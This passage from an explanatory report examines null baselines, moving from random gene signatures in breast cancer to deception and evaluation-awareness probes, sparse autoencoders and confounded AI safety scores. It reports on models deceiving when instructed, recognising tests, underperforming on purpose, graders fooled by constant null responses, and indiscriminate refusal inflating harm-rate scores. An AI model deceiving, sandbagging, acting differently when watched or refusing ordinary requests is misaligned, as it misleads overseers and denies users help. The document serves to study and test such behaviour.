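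Wong and Wilson Goh also built a signature that passed in all seven data sets. They took five published signatures that had lost much of their significance when the known proliferation genes were removed, and kept the 83 genes that appeared in at least two of the five. Random signatures of the same size rarely passed in all seven, although some beat known signatures on individual data sets. *Robust prognostic value of a knowledge-based proliferation signature across large patient microarray* similarly reports that none of 10,000 random signatures was significant in every data set. But 81 of the 83 genes in Wong and Goh's signature are associated with proliferation. Their signature seems to do better because it measures the shared proliferation factor more reliably than random genes do, so its success isn't evidence of a separate mechanism.

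Goh and Wong report in *Why breast cancer signatures are no better than random signatures explained* (2018) that large random signatures rich in proliferation genes tend to outperform published ones. Removing those genes weakens the random signatures but cannot completely remove the confounding, because nearly every gene correlates with proliferation to some extent. The researchers found the same problem in other cancers, where it is especially strong, and to a lesser degree in diseases that don't involve proliferation.

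Some published signatures do better than most random gene sets. *A program to identify prognostic and predictive gene signatures* tested a 12-gene breast cancer signature on a validation set against 10,000 random signatures of 12 genes. About 20% of the random signatures were significant, but the published one ranked 89th, in the top 1%. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* used a more demanding baseline for a 36-gene signature. The researchers had selected the 36 genes from a pool of 225, so they drew random pools of 225 genes and put each through the same selection. Of more than five million random signatures, 1,138 were significant in three groups of patients and none in a fourth. The published signature did better than most of them.

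### Shuffling patients and choosing random genes

Saberi Ansar and colleagues defended the published signatures with a permutation test in *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019). For each of 48 signatures, they shuffled the NKI patients' outcomes 1,000 times and recomputed the p-value. Their "empirical p-value" is the share of shuffles that gave a p-value at least as low as the real outcomes did, corrected for multiple testing. Forty of the 48 signatures passed.

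The defence doesn't meet the original criticism, because the two tests have different null baselines:

| Null baseline | What the researcher randomises | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | The patients' outcomes | The signature is related to outcome in some way |
| Random signatures | The choice of genes | The signature predicts better than most arbitrary sets of the same size |

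The permutation test shuffles the outcomes, which breaks every link between genes and survival, including the link through proliferation. A random signature that tracks proliferation is related to survival, so it can pass the test too. Venet and colleagues had never disputed that most published signatures were related to survival, only what follows from that.

Saberi Ansar and colleagues also conclude that most random signatures are not significant, and selected only 937 of 48,000. But they required these to have an empirical p-value of zero and a logarithm of the ordinary p-value below −10, whereas they had judged the published signatures at an empirical p-value of 0.05, so the two success rates aren't comparable. The rest of their study fits the shared-factor explanation fairly well. They scored genes by how often each appeared in the 937 signatures, spread the scores through a network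 of interacting proteins, and looked up the biological pathways of the top genes. Of 22 pathways, 14 were directly involved in cancer, mostly through the cell cycle, proliferation and cell self-renewal.

*The limits of molecular signatures for pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma subtyping* describes using both baselines, with 1,000 runs on random genes and another 1,000 on shuffled labels. It reports that some random gene sets matched or beat published signatures at telling tumour subtypes apart.

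### Can the genes' known functions explain a prediction?

A random signature may happen to include genes that do the same job as those in the published one. Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer are lacking a sensible biological meaning*, designed a test to rule this out. For each of 48 signatures, they removed its genes and every other gene that a public catalogue of gene functions listed under any of the same biological processes. They then drew 1,000 random sets from the remaining genes, each the same size as the signature. In one version of the test, they also removed 664 genes related to proliferation.

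For every signature, some of these sets still predicted outcome significantly, even after a Bonferroni correction. The share of successful sets was slightly below 5% for at most five signatures and above 80% for some others. Removing the proliferation genes as well did not change the main result, and Manjang and colleagues found similar results in a larger set of Swedish patients. They conclude that the signatures are black boxes that can predict outcome but are no use for revealing causes.

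The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Manjang and colleagues treat a random set as predicting as well as the published signature whenever the random set's p-value is significant, but two significant signatures can differ greatly in how well they predict. A gene with no catalogued role in proliferation may also still correlate with it, so a random set with an "entirely different" biological meaning could be measuring the same thing as the original. The test does establish that the recorded functions of a signature's genes don't explain why it predicts. Finding many wound-healing genes in a successful signature therefore doesn't show that wound healing affects survival.

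### A useful test whose genes are not special

The 70-gene signature sold as MammaPrint is one of the best known in breast cancer. Stark (2019), in the lecture slides *Prognostic gene signatures*, reports that 2,905 of 10,000 random 70-gene signatures outperformed it. The slides don't explain how performance was scored, so the figure is only a rough guide. Stark's explanation is that many genes correlate with survival to a similar degree, and their ranking changes with the patients in the sample.

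The same signature did well in a large clinical trial, MINDACT, which enrolled 6,693 patients in nine European countries between 2007 and 2011. Doctors assessed each patient's risk once from clinical features and once from the 70 genes. Patients received chemotherapy if both assessments showed high risk and did not if both showed low risk. If the assessments disagreed, patients were randomly assigned to be treated according to one or the other (EORTC, *Long term results from MINDACT trial confirm importance of gene expression signature*, 2021).

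The investigators were most interested in patients with high clinical risk and low genomic risk. They had specified in advance that, among those who went without chemotherapy, the confidence interval for five-year survival free of distant metastases should be entirely above 92%. *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice* reports a rate of 94.7%, with an interval of 92.5% to 96.2%. The rate with chemotherapy was 1.5 percentage points higher, but the difference was not significant.

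Longer follow-up complicated the result. MDedge's *Early breast cancer* (2021) reports that after eight years the rates were 92.0% with chemotherapy and 89.4% without. Chemotherapy did not benefit women over 50, but it raised the eight-year rate for women 50 or younger by a significant 5.0 percentage points. So the test supports leaving out chemotherapy more clearly for older patients than for younger ones.

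MINDACT did not compare the 70 genes with 70 random ones or with a simple measure of proliferation. That comparison would help someone choose between tests, since a cheaper one might work as well, but it would not change the outcomes of the patients who went without chemotherapy. Venet and colleagues had already written in 2011 that their study had "no bearing" on the signatures' usefulness in the clinic.

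The developer with 40 transcripts could face the same situation. Suppose the labels are now genuine, deceptive answers tend to be longer than honest ones, and many of the 4,096 activations rise with length. A probe built on 100 neurons supposedly involved in deception and a probe built on 100 random neurons might then both predict held-out labels well. If they did equally well, that would refute the claim that the chosen neurons are special, and the first probe's accuracy would no longer be evidence that it measures deception in particular. The factor shared by both sets of neurons might be length, or even deception itself if the model represents it across many neurons. To test whether it is length, the developer could adjust the activations for length, as Venet and colleagues adjusted gene expression for proliferation. In AI benchmarks, general capability can be a shared factor of this kind.

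If length were the factor, the probe could still help pick out transcripts to review, as long as deceptive answers remained longer. But a lower score would not show that a new version of the model was more honest, because a change that only shortened the answers would also lower the score.

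## Do probes of a model's internals beat random baselines?

A probe can score well on a language model because it has fitted noise, or because it has picked up something that thousands of other features also reflect. A null baseline can expose either problem, but only if it is chosen for that problem. In published comparisons, probes usually beat guessing by a wide margin, but their lead over a random network or a random set of features is often much smaller and sometimes absent.

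### The Monte Carlo test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a test that works with any null baseline:

1. Run the whole method on the real data and record its score, such as a probe's cross-validated AUROC.
2. Build a null version of the data or the network, in which the claimed effect is absent by construction.
3. Run the whole method on the null version, including any choice of features or layer, and record the score.
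4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B null scores.
5. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

Suppose the developer with 40 transcripts has a probe with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.80. The developer shuffles the labels 99 times, and three of the shuffled runs reach 0.80 or more. The p-value is then 4/100, or 0.04.

The added 1 counts the real score. If the claimed effect is absent, the real score is one more draw from the same distribution as the null scores, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. It therefore lands in the top k with probability k/(B + 1), which is the value the formula gives for a score ranked kth. Without the 1, a probe that beat all 20 null runs would get a p-value of zero, even though chance alone produces that result one time in 21. Saberi Ansar and colleagues reported "empirical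 p-values of zero" for gene signatures because their formula leaves out the 1.

Twenty null runs are therefore enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048, but a single null score that matches the real one raises the p-value to 0.095. With 100 runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and it stays below 0.05 even if four null scores match the real one. A developer who tests 12 layers separately and applies the Bonferroni correction needs at least 239 runs for each layer. It is simpler to record the best layer's score in every null run and compare those scores with the best layer's score in the real run.

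### Nulls for a fitted signature

What a low p-value means depends on how the developer built the null versions.

| Null version | What stays the same | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations, fitting procedure | Would the procedure do as well if the labels had nothing to do with the activations? |
| Randomly chosen features | Labels, number of features, fitting procedure | Are the chosen features better than others? |
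| Unfitted random direction | Activations, labels | Does an arbitrary weighted sum of activations separate the classes? |
| Randomly initialised network | Texts, labels, architecture, fitting procedure | Did the network's training add anything that the probe uses? |
| Control task | Texts, activations, fitting procedure | Can the probe succeed by memorising a label for each word? |

As with the gene signatures, a baseline of randomly chosen neurons could reveal that a probe relied on a shared factor such as transcript length, but a shuffled-label baseline would not.

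In 2019, when many researchers were using probes to look for grammar in language models, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, in which every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. If it learns them nearly as well as it learns real parts of speech, its accuracy on parts of speech is poor evidence about the model. Yoo and Skapars (2026) summarise the argument in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, saying that high accuracy is not enough because the probe may have learned the task itself or exploited surface features of the text.

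*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further nulls, including partly trained networks and random rotations, which mix all of a layer's activations. A rotation keeps everything that an ordinary linear probe can use, so the probe's accuracy should not change. Rotations can therefore test a claim about individual neurons but not a claim that the layer contains some information. Rotations and shuffled labels also take little compute, because the developer can reuse activations already recorded.

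### Probes on untrained networks

Earlier work found that probes can extract information from networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the Monte Carlo test to this problem in three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks and tenfold cross-validation.

In the first, the researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. They used 1,000 sentences and averaged BERT's activations over each one, one layer at a time. The probe clearly beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish trained BERT from the same architecture with random weights at any layer, although the later layers showed a rising trend in BERT's favour.

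A probe can detect sentiment using an untrained network because the network still gives each word its own arbitrary list of numbers. The average of these lists over a sentence retains some information about which words occurred. The probe can then learn from labelled examples that "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

The second experiment probed for the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers significantly outperformed the random networks. Even their advantage over random networks was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common part of speech.

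The third experiment tested whether the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, for a place name encode the place's latitude and longitude. Here the researchers randomised the processing layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each piece of text in the model. A linear rule applied to the embeddings alone gave an R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the rule can predict, of about 0.45. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the randomised models.

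The geography result is strong evidence that the trained layers do something useful with location, but it also shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of null. If the baseline had been guessing, the whole R² of 0.45 would have been attributed to the model's processing, even though most of it was present before any processing took place. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, the comparison would have measured the combined contribution of the layers and the embeddings.

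### If a probe only ties with a random network

A random network still carries information from its input, so a trained model may still contain the information even if probing it works no better than probing a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about the layers that failed the part-of-speech test, noting that much of the information is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training added to the information already there. A non-significant difference also doesn't mean that the two networks are equal, particularly when the later layers show a trend.

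A tie between a probe and its baseline matters more for some claims than for others. Someone who wants to flag suspicious transcripts can use a probe that detects deception from the wording, though a classifier trained on the text alone might do the same job with less compute. But a developer who reports that a model's internal tendency to deceive has fallen needs evidence that the probe measures more than the wording.

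### Random directions and evaluation awareness

Test awareness is a possible explanation for Astra's better results in OpenAI's simulation, and it may also show in a model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes for this awareness in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. At each layer, the researchers averaged the 16 differences in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations extend along that direction.

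Heidari and colleagues tested each probe on 100 real conversations and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten samples. At the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 in every model. As a control, they replaced the probe with random directions, whose AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer. They take this to confirm that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

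The random-direction control supports a weaker conclusion because it does not test for overfitting. Random directions are not fitted to the data, so they will score near chance however badly the probe overfits. In the example with meaningless labels, the developer's probe classified all 40 transcripts correctly, while random directions would have averaged an AUROC of 0.5 on the same transcripts. A baseline that measures overfitting has to be fitted in the same way as the probe.

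The average of 0.5 is also uninformative because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either direction. The average will therefore be 0.5 for any two groups of prompts, even if most directions separate them almost perfectly. Only the spread of the scores is informative. Heidari and colleagues report a narrow spread, so random directions hardly separated the two kinds of prompt. But the researchers acknowledge that the conversations and the benchmark prompts also differ in topic, style and length, so a direction that reflected style could beat random directions too.

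The 16 pairs used to build the direction were not used to test it, so overfitting is not the main concern in this study. The researchers could still easily build a more demanding null by randomly choosing which prompt in each pair to label as the evaluation, rebuilding the direction, and recording the result at its best layer. There are 65,536 ways to assign the labels. The null directions would come from real differences between prompts and would benefit from the choice of layer just as the probe does. Showing that the probe responds to evaluation in particular would require test prompts matched for style.

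Random directions were more useful in the study's second experiment, which examined whether the probe predicts when a model remarks that it may be in a test. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and an LLM judge rated every response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its answer to the evaluator). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The researchers took the strongest correlation between probe score and rating at any layer, ignoring its sign, and compared it with the strongest from any of ten sets of random directions. The null scores no longer average out to a fixed value because this measure ignores sign and includes the choice of layer.

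The probe scored below the random baseline in four of the six models. It scored above the baseline in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124), but neither result is statistically significant, since a probe that beats ten null runs has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09. Adding the direction to the activations while a model wrote its answer raised the ratings in several models, by up to 1.5 points, so a direction can influence what a model writes without predicting which prompts will lead the model to make a remark.

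### Deception probes in new settings

Deception probes often look almost perfect on data like their training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained them on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main data set combined 1,000 factual questions with instructions to answer honestly and instructions to answer falsely. On held-out examples, the AUROC at the best layer was at least 0.998 for every model.

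Such a score is unlikely to be due to chance, but the probe may have detected something other than lying. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may not have lied, mostly because it gave the correct answer despite being instructed to deceive. The probe scored these failed lies as deceptive about as reliably as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively at 27 billion parameters. Kumar concludes that the probe detects that the model has been instructed to deceive. That might reflect an intention to deceive, or merely the presence of a different instruction.

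Kumar also trained a classifier on text alone, and its AUROC was only about 0.48 to 0.56. The classifier seems to have received only the responses, since the instructions would have revealed the labels. The probe did have information about the instructions, because a model's activations at the end of a response depend on everything before it. An untrained Gemma would have processed the instructions too, so it would be a better null here than the text classifier.

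The probes did much worse when Kumar told the models to answer in an unusual style, such as a pirate's or a robot's. Averaged over eight styles, the AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The AUROC rose to 0.979 and 0.983, and Kumar attributes the earlier drop to narrow training data.

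For the larger model, most of the recovery came with a change of layer. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 the probe without any extra training data already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles. At layer 27, it had averaged 0.485 on the same styles. Adding styles to the training data raised the layer 34 score from 0.921 to 0.983. Kumar mentions the change of layer among the study's limitations, but the headline comparison does not adjust for it.

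Changing the kind of deception reduced the probes' performance more. Kumar trained separate probes on factual lies, role-play and statements that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. In the largest model, each probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own kind of deception. But the factual-lie probe had an AUROC of 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs, meaning it rated the honest example as more deceptive in about 85% of pairs. If a developer used that probe to compare two versions of a model on such statements, a lower deception score could mean more deception.

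A probe can score poorly on new material because the activations lack the information or because the probe uses the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars distinguished between these explanations in Llama 3.1 8B by training a probe on role-play scenarios and testing it on three other data sets. They also trained probes directly on each of those three data sets, restricting these probes to 100 principal components of the role-play activations.

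| Test data | Trained on role-play | Trained on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Denying insider trading when asked | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

So the activations did contain the information, and the role-play probe had learned a direction that transferred badly. (How much of the 0.869 to 0.950 comes from the wording alone is a separate question, which an untrained Llama could help to answer.)

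Yoo and Skapars then looked for components that would transfer. An LLM judge without access to the test data read examples that scored high or low on each component and rated how general the contrast seemed. A role-play probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. On both, it clearly beat a probe restricted to the 19 components with the most variance. A baseline analogous to random gene signatures would use many random draws of 19 components from the 100 to show how often a random set transfers as well.

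### Permutation tests that fail

A large effect can fail a permutation test when it rests on few cases. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, studied 12 combinations of model and attack type, with 60 harmful prompts in each. They measured how strongly the model's next-word scores favoured complying over refusing, and calculated how far successful attacks differed from the average attack on this measure. To test each difference, they shuffled the labels "success" and "failure" 10,000 times. They then applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results.

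Seven displacements passed and five failed. The size of the displacement was a poor guide to the outcome:

| Displacement | Successful attacks out of 60 | p-value before correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 11 | below 0.001 | Passed |
| 0.34 | 35 | 0.070 | Failed |
| 0.93 | 3 | 0.054 | Failed |
| 1.03 | 3 | 0.001 | Passed |

The average of only three successes can easily be far from the rest by chance, so the displacement of 0.93 was not convincing. The other combination with three successes passed because hardly any random sets of three prompts were displaced as far.

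High success rates can't be the reason some combinations failed the test, although Park and colleagues give that explanation. A high success rate shrinks the displacement by definition, but shuffling keeps the number of successes fixed, so the null displacements shrink by the same factor. In one high-success combination that failed the test, with 46 successes, the study's measures separated successes from failures with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.55, so there was probably little for the test to find.

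A test can also fail because the null is badly chosen, as seems to have happened in Kumar's study. For each kind of deception, Kumar computed the principal components of the differences between deceptive and honest activations, then compared them with 1,000 null versions made by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. No component stood out from the null versions, so Kumar infers that deception does not form a statistically significant linear subspace. Yet a probe using only five components of the activations reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

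The algebra suggests that almost no data could have passed this test. The variance of the differences along any direction is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Flipping signs leaves the squares unchanged and pulls the mean towards zero, so the null versions have at least as much variance as the real data, apart from small random deviations. The gap is widest along the direction in which deceptive activations consistently differ from honest ones, which is where a probe would find its signal. (If the analysis didn't subtract the mean, flipping signs would change nothing.) Kumar's results fit this explanation, since the largest real component in the two models tested in detail was between 0.80 and 1.00 times the threshold. Running the test on artificial data with a known signal would have revealed the problem.

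### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers also search activations for meaningful features without using labels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to express each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each direction will match a concept, such as legal language or deception, and often judge the result by how interpretable the directions look.

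Random networks can pass that kind of inspection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. One baseline fixed the dictionary directions at random values. Another fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each direction, also at random values. A third let the directions move during training but kept them close to their random starting points. The rest of the autoencoder trained normally in all three.

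The researchers compared these baselines with fully trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. Their headline figures are:

| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

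The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to check which ones an autoencoder recovered. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real models, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, so an autoencoder can evidently reproduce activations fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

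These results make the usual scores weaker evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's real features. A developer who reports that a "deception feature" became less active after a change would first have to show that the feature tracks deception better than the best-matching feature from a partly random dictionary.

However, the baselines are only partly random. The third one, which matched the trained autoencoders on interpretability, let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at or above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting point is almost at right angles to any given concept. A direction that moves as far as the rule allows can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that concept, so this baseline had considerable room to learn. The version with completely fixed directions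 is a stricter null for testing whether the learned directions matter.

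## What besides greater safety can improve a safety score?

Behavioural scores need null baselines too, because a harm rate can fall for reasons other than greater safety. In the running example, harmful responses fell from 10 of 40 to 4. The new version might be more capable, refuse more often, or write answers too muddled to do any harm. The developer might also have had a lucky training run or changed the test, or the model might have recognised that it was being tested. For each explanation, the developer can measure or estimate the score it would produce alone, and check whether the new version scored better than that.

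### General capability

More capable models answer more questions correctly, including the questions in many safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the overlap in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They computed the first principal component of the 12 scores, which captured about 71% of the variation, and used it as a capability score.
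3. They gathered the same models' scores on safety benchmarks, arranging each scale so that higher meant safer.
4. They computed the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety score. This measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
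| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Holds good conversations, according to an LLM judge | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. The 12 ability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. By the shared-factor formula used earlier for genes, a thirteenth ability test would correlate with the capability score at about 0.81. TruthfulQA and ETHICS therefore ranked these models much as another ability test would have.

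Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The safety gain may still be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users whatever the reason. But it doesn't show that a safety method worked, and the same rise in capability may also give the model more knowledge about weapons.

A better metric can sometimes reduce a safety score's overlap with accuracy. Ren and colleagues looked at calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy across language models, because its formula contains a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. A measure without that term had a correlation of only 0.20.

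These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small models released between 2019 and 2025 and found almost no correlation (0.10) between a model's parameter count and its average safety score. This result doesn't overturn the earlier one, because parameter count is only a rough guide to capability.

To build a null baseline, a developer can plot safety scores against capability for many existing models, fit a line, and use it to predict the new version's safety score from its capability. Only a gain beyond that prediction suggests progress in safety specifically. But even when capability and safety scores have a correlation of 0.81, the standard deviation of safety scores around the line is about 59% of their overall standard deviation, so one model scoring slightly above the line is weak evidence of such progress.

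The developer can run both versions of the model on ordinary ability tests. If they do equally well, greater capability is unlikely to explain the fall from 10 harmful responses to 4. Based on the 2024 correlations, a more capable model would probably do slightly worse on jailbreak prompts.

### More refusals

A model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero, so the developer also needs to test both versions on harmless requests, preferably ones that look dangerous.

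Most models that refuse too much still answer many requests, so a random refuser is a better baseline for them. Suppose the developer kept the old version and added a filter that blocked 60% of all prompts at random. The expected number of harmful responses would fall from 10 to 4, as in the example, even though the filter had no information about harm. The filter would also block 60% of harmless prompts. If the new version refused only 20% of the harmless prompts that the old one answered, indiscriminate refusal would explain a fall from 10 harmful responses to about 8, and the remaining fall to 4 would need another explanation.

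Overall accuracy can be misleading when a test mixes harmful and harmless requests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used 125 prompts that a model should refuse and 375 that it should answer. A model that refused everything would get 25% of these right, and one that answered everything would get 75%. The rates of wrongly answering and wrongly refusing are therefore more useful than overall accuracy.

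Excessive caution can also show up in multiple-choice answers. BBQ asks questions about people in short passages, only some of which contain the answer. When a passage doesn't, the right choice is "unknown", so a model that always chose "unknown" would look free of bias on those passages. In one of Gringras's set-ups, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answers for bias, errors and other faults. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on passages without the answer but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages with it. A developer could have claimed an improvement by reporting only the first result.

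### Answers too poor to be harmful

A model can also avoid doing harm because it can't write a coherent answer. In most of the tests that Shaik and colleagues ran, an LLM judge gave each response 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was safe, and 0.5 if it was not clearly either. Small models often got 0.5 for text that was irrelevant or made no sense.

GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, outscored Llama 3.2 3B on AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on regulations and company policies. The Llama model has about 3 billion parameters and went through safety training.

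| | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7% | 43% |
| Ambiguous | 69% | 7% |
| Safe | 24% | 50% |
| Average score | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Average if ambiguous counts as harmful | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Average without ambiguous responses | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The models' ranking depends on how the researcher treats ambiguous responses. A suitable null baseline is a program that always prints the same nonsense. If the judge called its output ambiguous, the program would have a harm rate of zero and an average score of 0.5. It would then have outscored 17 of the 26 models on AirBench.

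Ambiguous labels were more common for less fluent responses, and a classifier could predict them on AirBench with a balanced accuracy of 80% for models it had not seen in training. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, two LLM judges gave the same label to 75% of responses. One chose "harmful" and the other "safe" for only 4% of responses, and most of the other disagreements were over whether a response was ambiguous.

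The study's SALAD-Bench results are less convincing. The judge produced a probability that a response was unsafe, and Shaik and colleagues created the ambiguous category by choosing cut-offs separately for each model. Differences in ambiguity rates between models could partly reflect those cut-offs.

Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the average score by the share of responses that are not ambiguous. This lowers GPT-2 Small's score to 0.18 and Llama's to 0.49, but it gives a model that always produces nonsense the same score, zero, as one that always produces harmful responses. Reporting the harmful, ambiguous and safe shares separately avoids this problem.

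Incompetence doesn't always improve a safety score. One small model got almost no BBQ questions right because it often wrote words such as "Okay" instead of choosing A, B or C. Larger models give far fewer ambiguous responses on AirBench, so incompetence matters less for the scores of leading chat models. It could still raise scores in agent tests, where a model may fail to complete a harmful task only because the task is too hard.

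Constant answers can also reveal weaknesses in the grader. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used three benchmarks of general helpfulness to test "null models", programs that gave the same response to every prompt. A 2023 version of GPT-4 graded the responses.

| Benchmark | Best null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
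| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues designed these responses to confuse the grader. Constant responses that contained only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the results don't suggest that graders normally reward empty text. A developer can easily check a safety grader by having it score a fixed refusal, an empty response and a fixed piece of nonsense, then publish those scores next to the model's.

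### Retraining as such

Developers often try to make a model safer by training it further. The extra training can change its behaviour even if the data have nothing to do with safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues studied this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), using 150 saved versions of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B.

The researchers trained both models on two general collections of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, from which earlier researchers had removed safety-related questions. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each model fulfilled.

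Ordinary training made both models substantially more harmful, but by varying amounts. In the study's most extreme case, Llama models trained for four passes through the same data, with the same settings but different seeds, fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. A developer who trained one model with an old method and one with a new method could therefore see a nine-point improvement even if the methods were equally safe. Typical gaps would be smaller, and some of this one may come from randomness in the responses.

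Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with Llama's own, to separate the effect of new content from that of the training process. Training Llama on its own answers changed its safety much less than the original answers had. With the Dolly questions, it became somewhat safer after one pass but ended slightly less safe than it started. Training without any safety material can therefore produce what looks like a small safety gain.

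The experiment also found very different effects from two kinds of neutral data, human-written answers and the model's own answers, though both were harmless. Fraser and colleagues attribute the difference to how new the content or format was to the model. A good control for safety training would therefore match the safety data in format, length and source as closely as possible and leave out only the safety content.

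This control can also make a method look better. Suppose a developer mixes safety examples into ordinary training data and the harm rate stays the same as the original model's. If the same training without those examples would have raised the rate by 20 points, the examples prevented that increase, but a comparison with only the original model would show no effect.

To check whether a better score is luck, the developer has to train several models on the safety data and several on neutral data. If the safety data have no effect, the chance that three safety-trained models all score better than three neutral ones is 1 in 20. With four of each, it is 1 in 70. Comparing one safety-trained model with five neutral ones also takes six models, but the safety-trained model would come first by luck one time in six. Repeating only the final stage of training may be feasible even when retraining the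 whole model is not.

### Changed test conditions

A score can improve because the developer changed the test. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post that Gringras published before the paper, describes a joint exercise in late 2024 in which government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model. According to the post, they got different results, which they traced to how their software read the answers and how long it allowed answers to be.

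Gringras investigated such effects on safety scores in a preregistered study, meaning that he had recorded his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. He tested six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model answered in four configurations:

| Configuration | How the model answers | Safe responses, all models and benchmarks |
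|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% |
| ReAct | Reasons step by step and can use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

He collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 he excluded, 2,000 were sycophancy responses from the wrong version of Gemini. The use of the wrong version was an unplanned change in test conditions.

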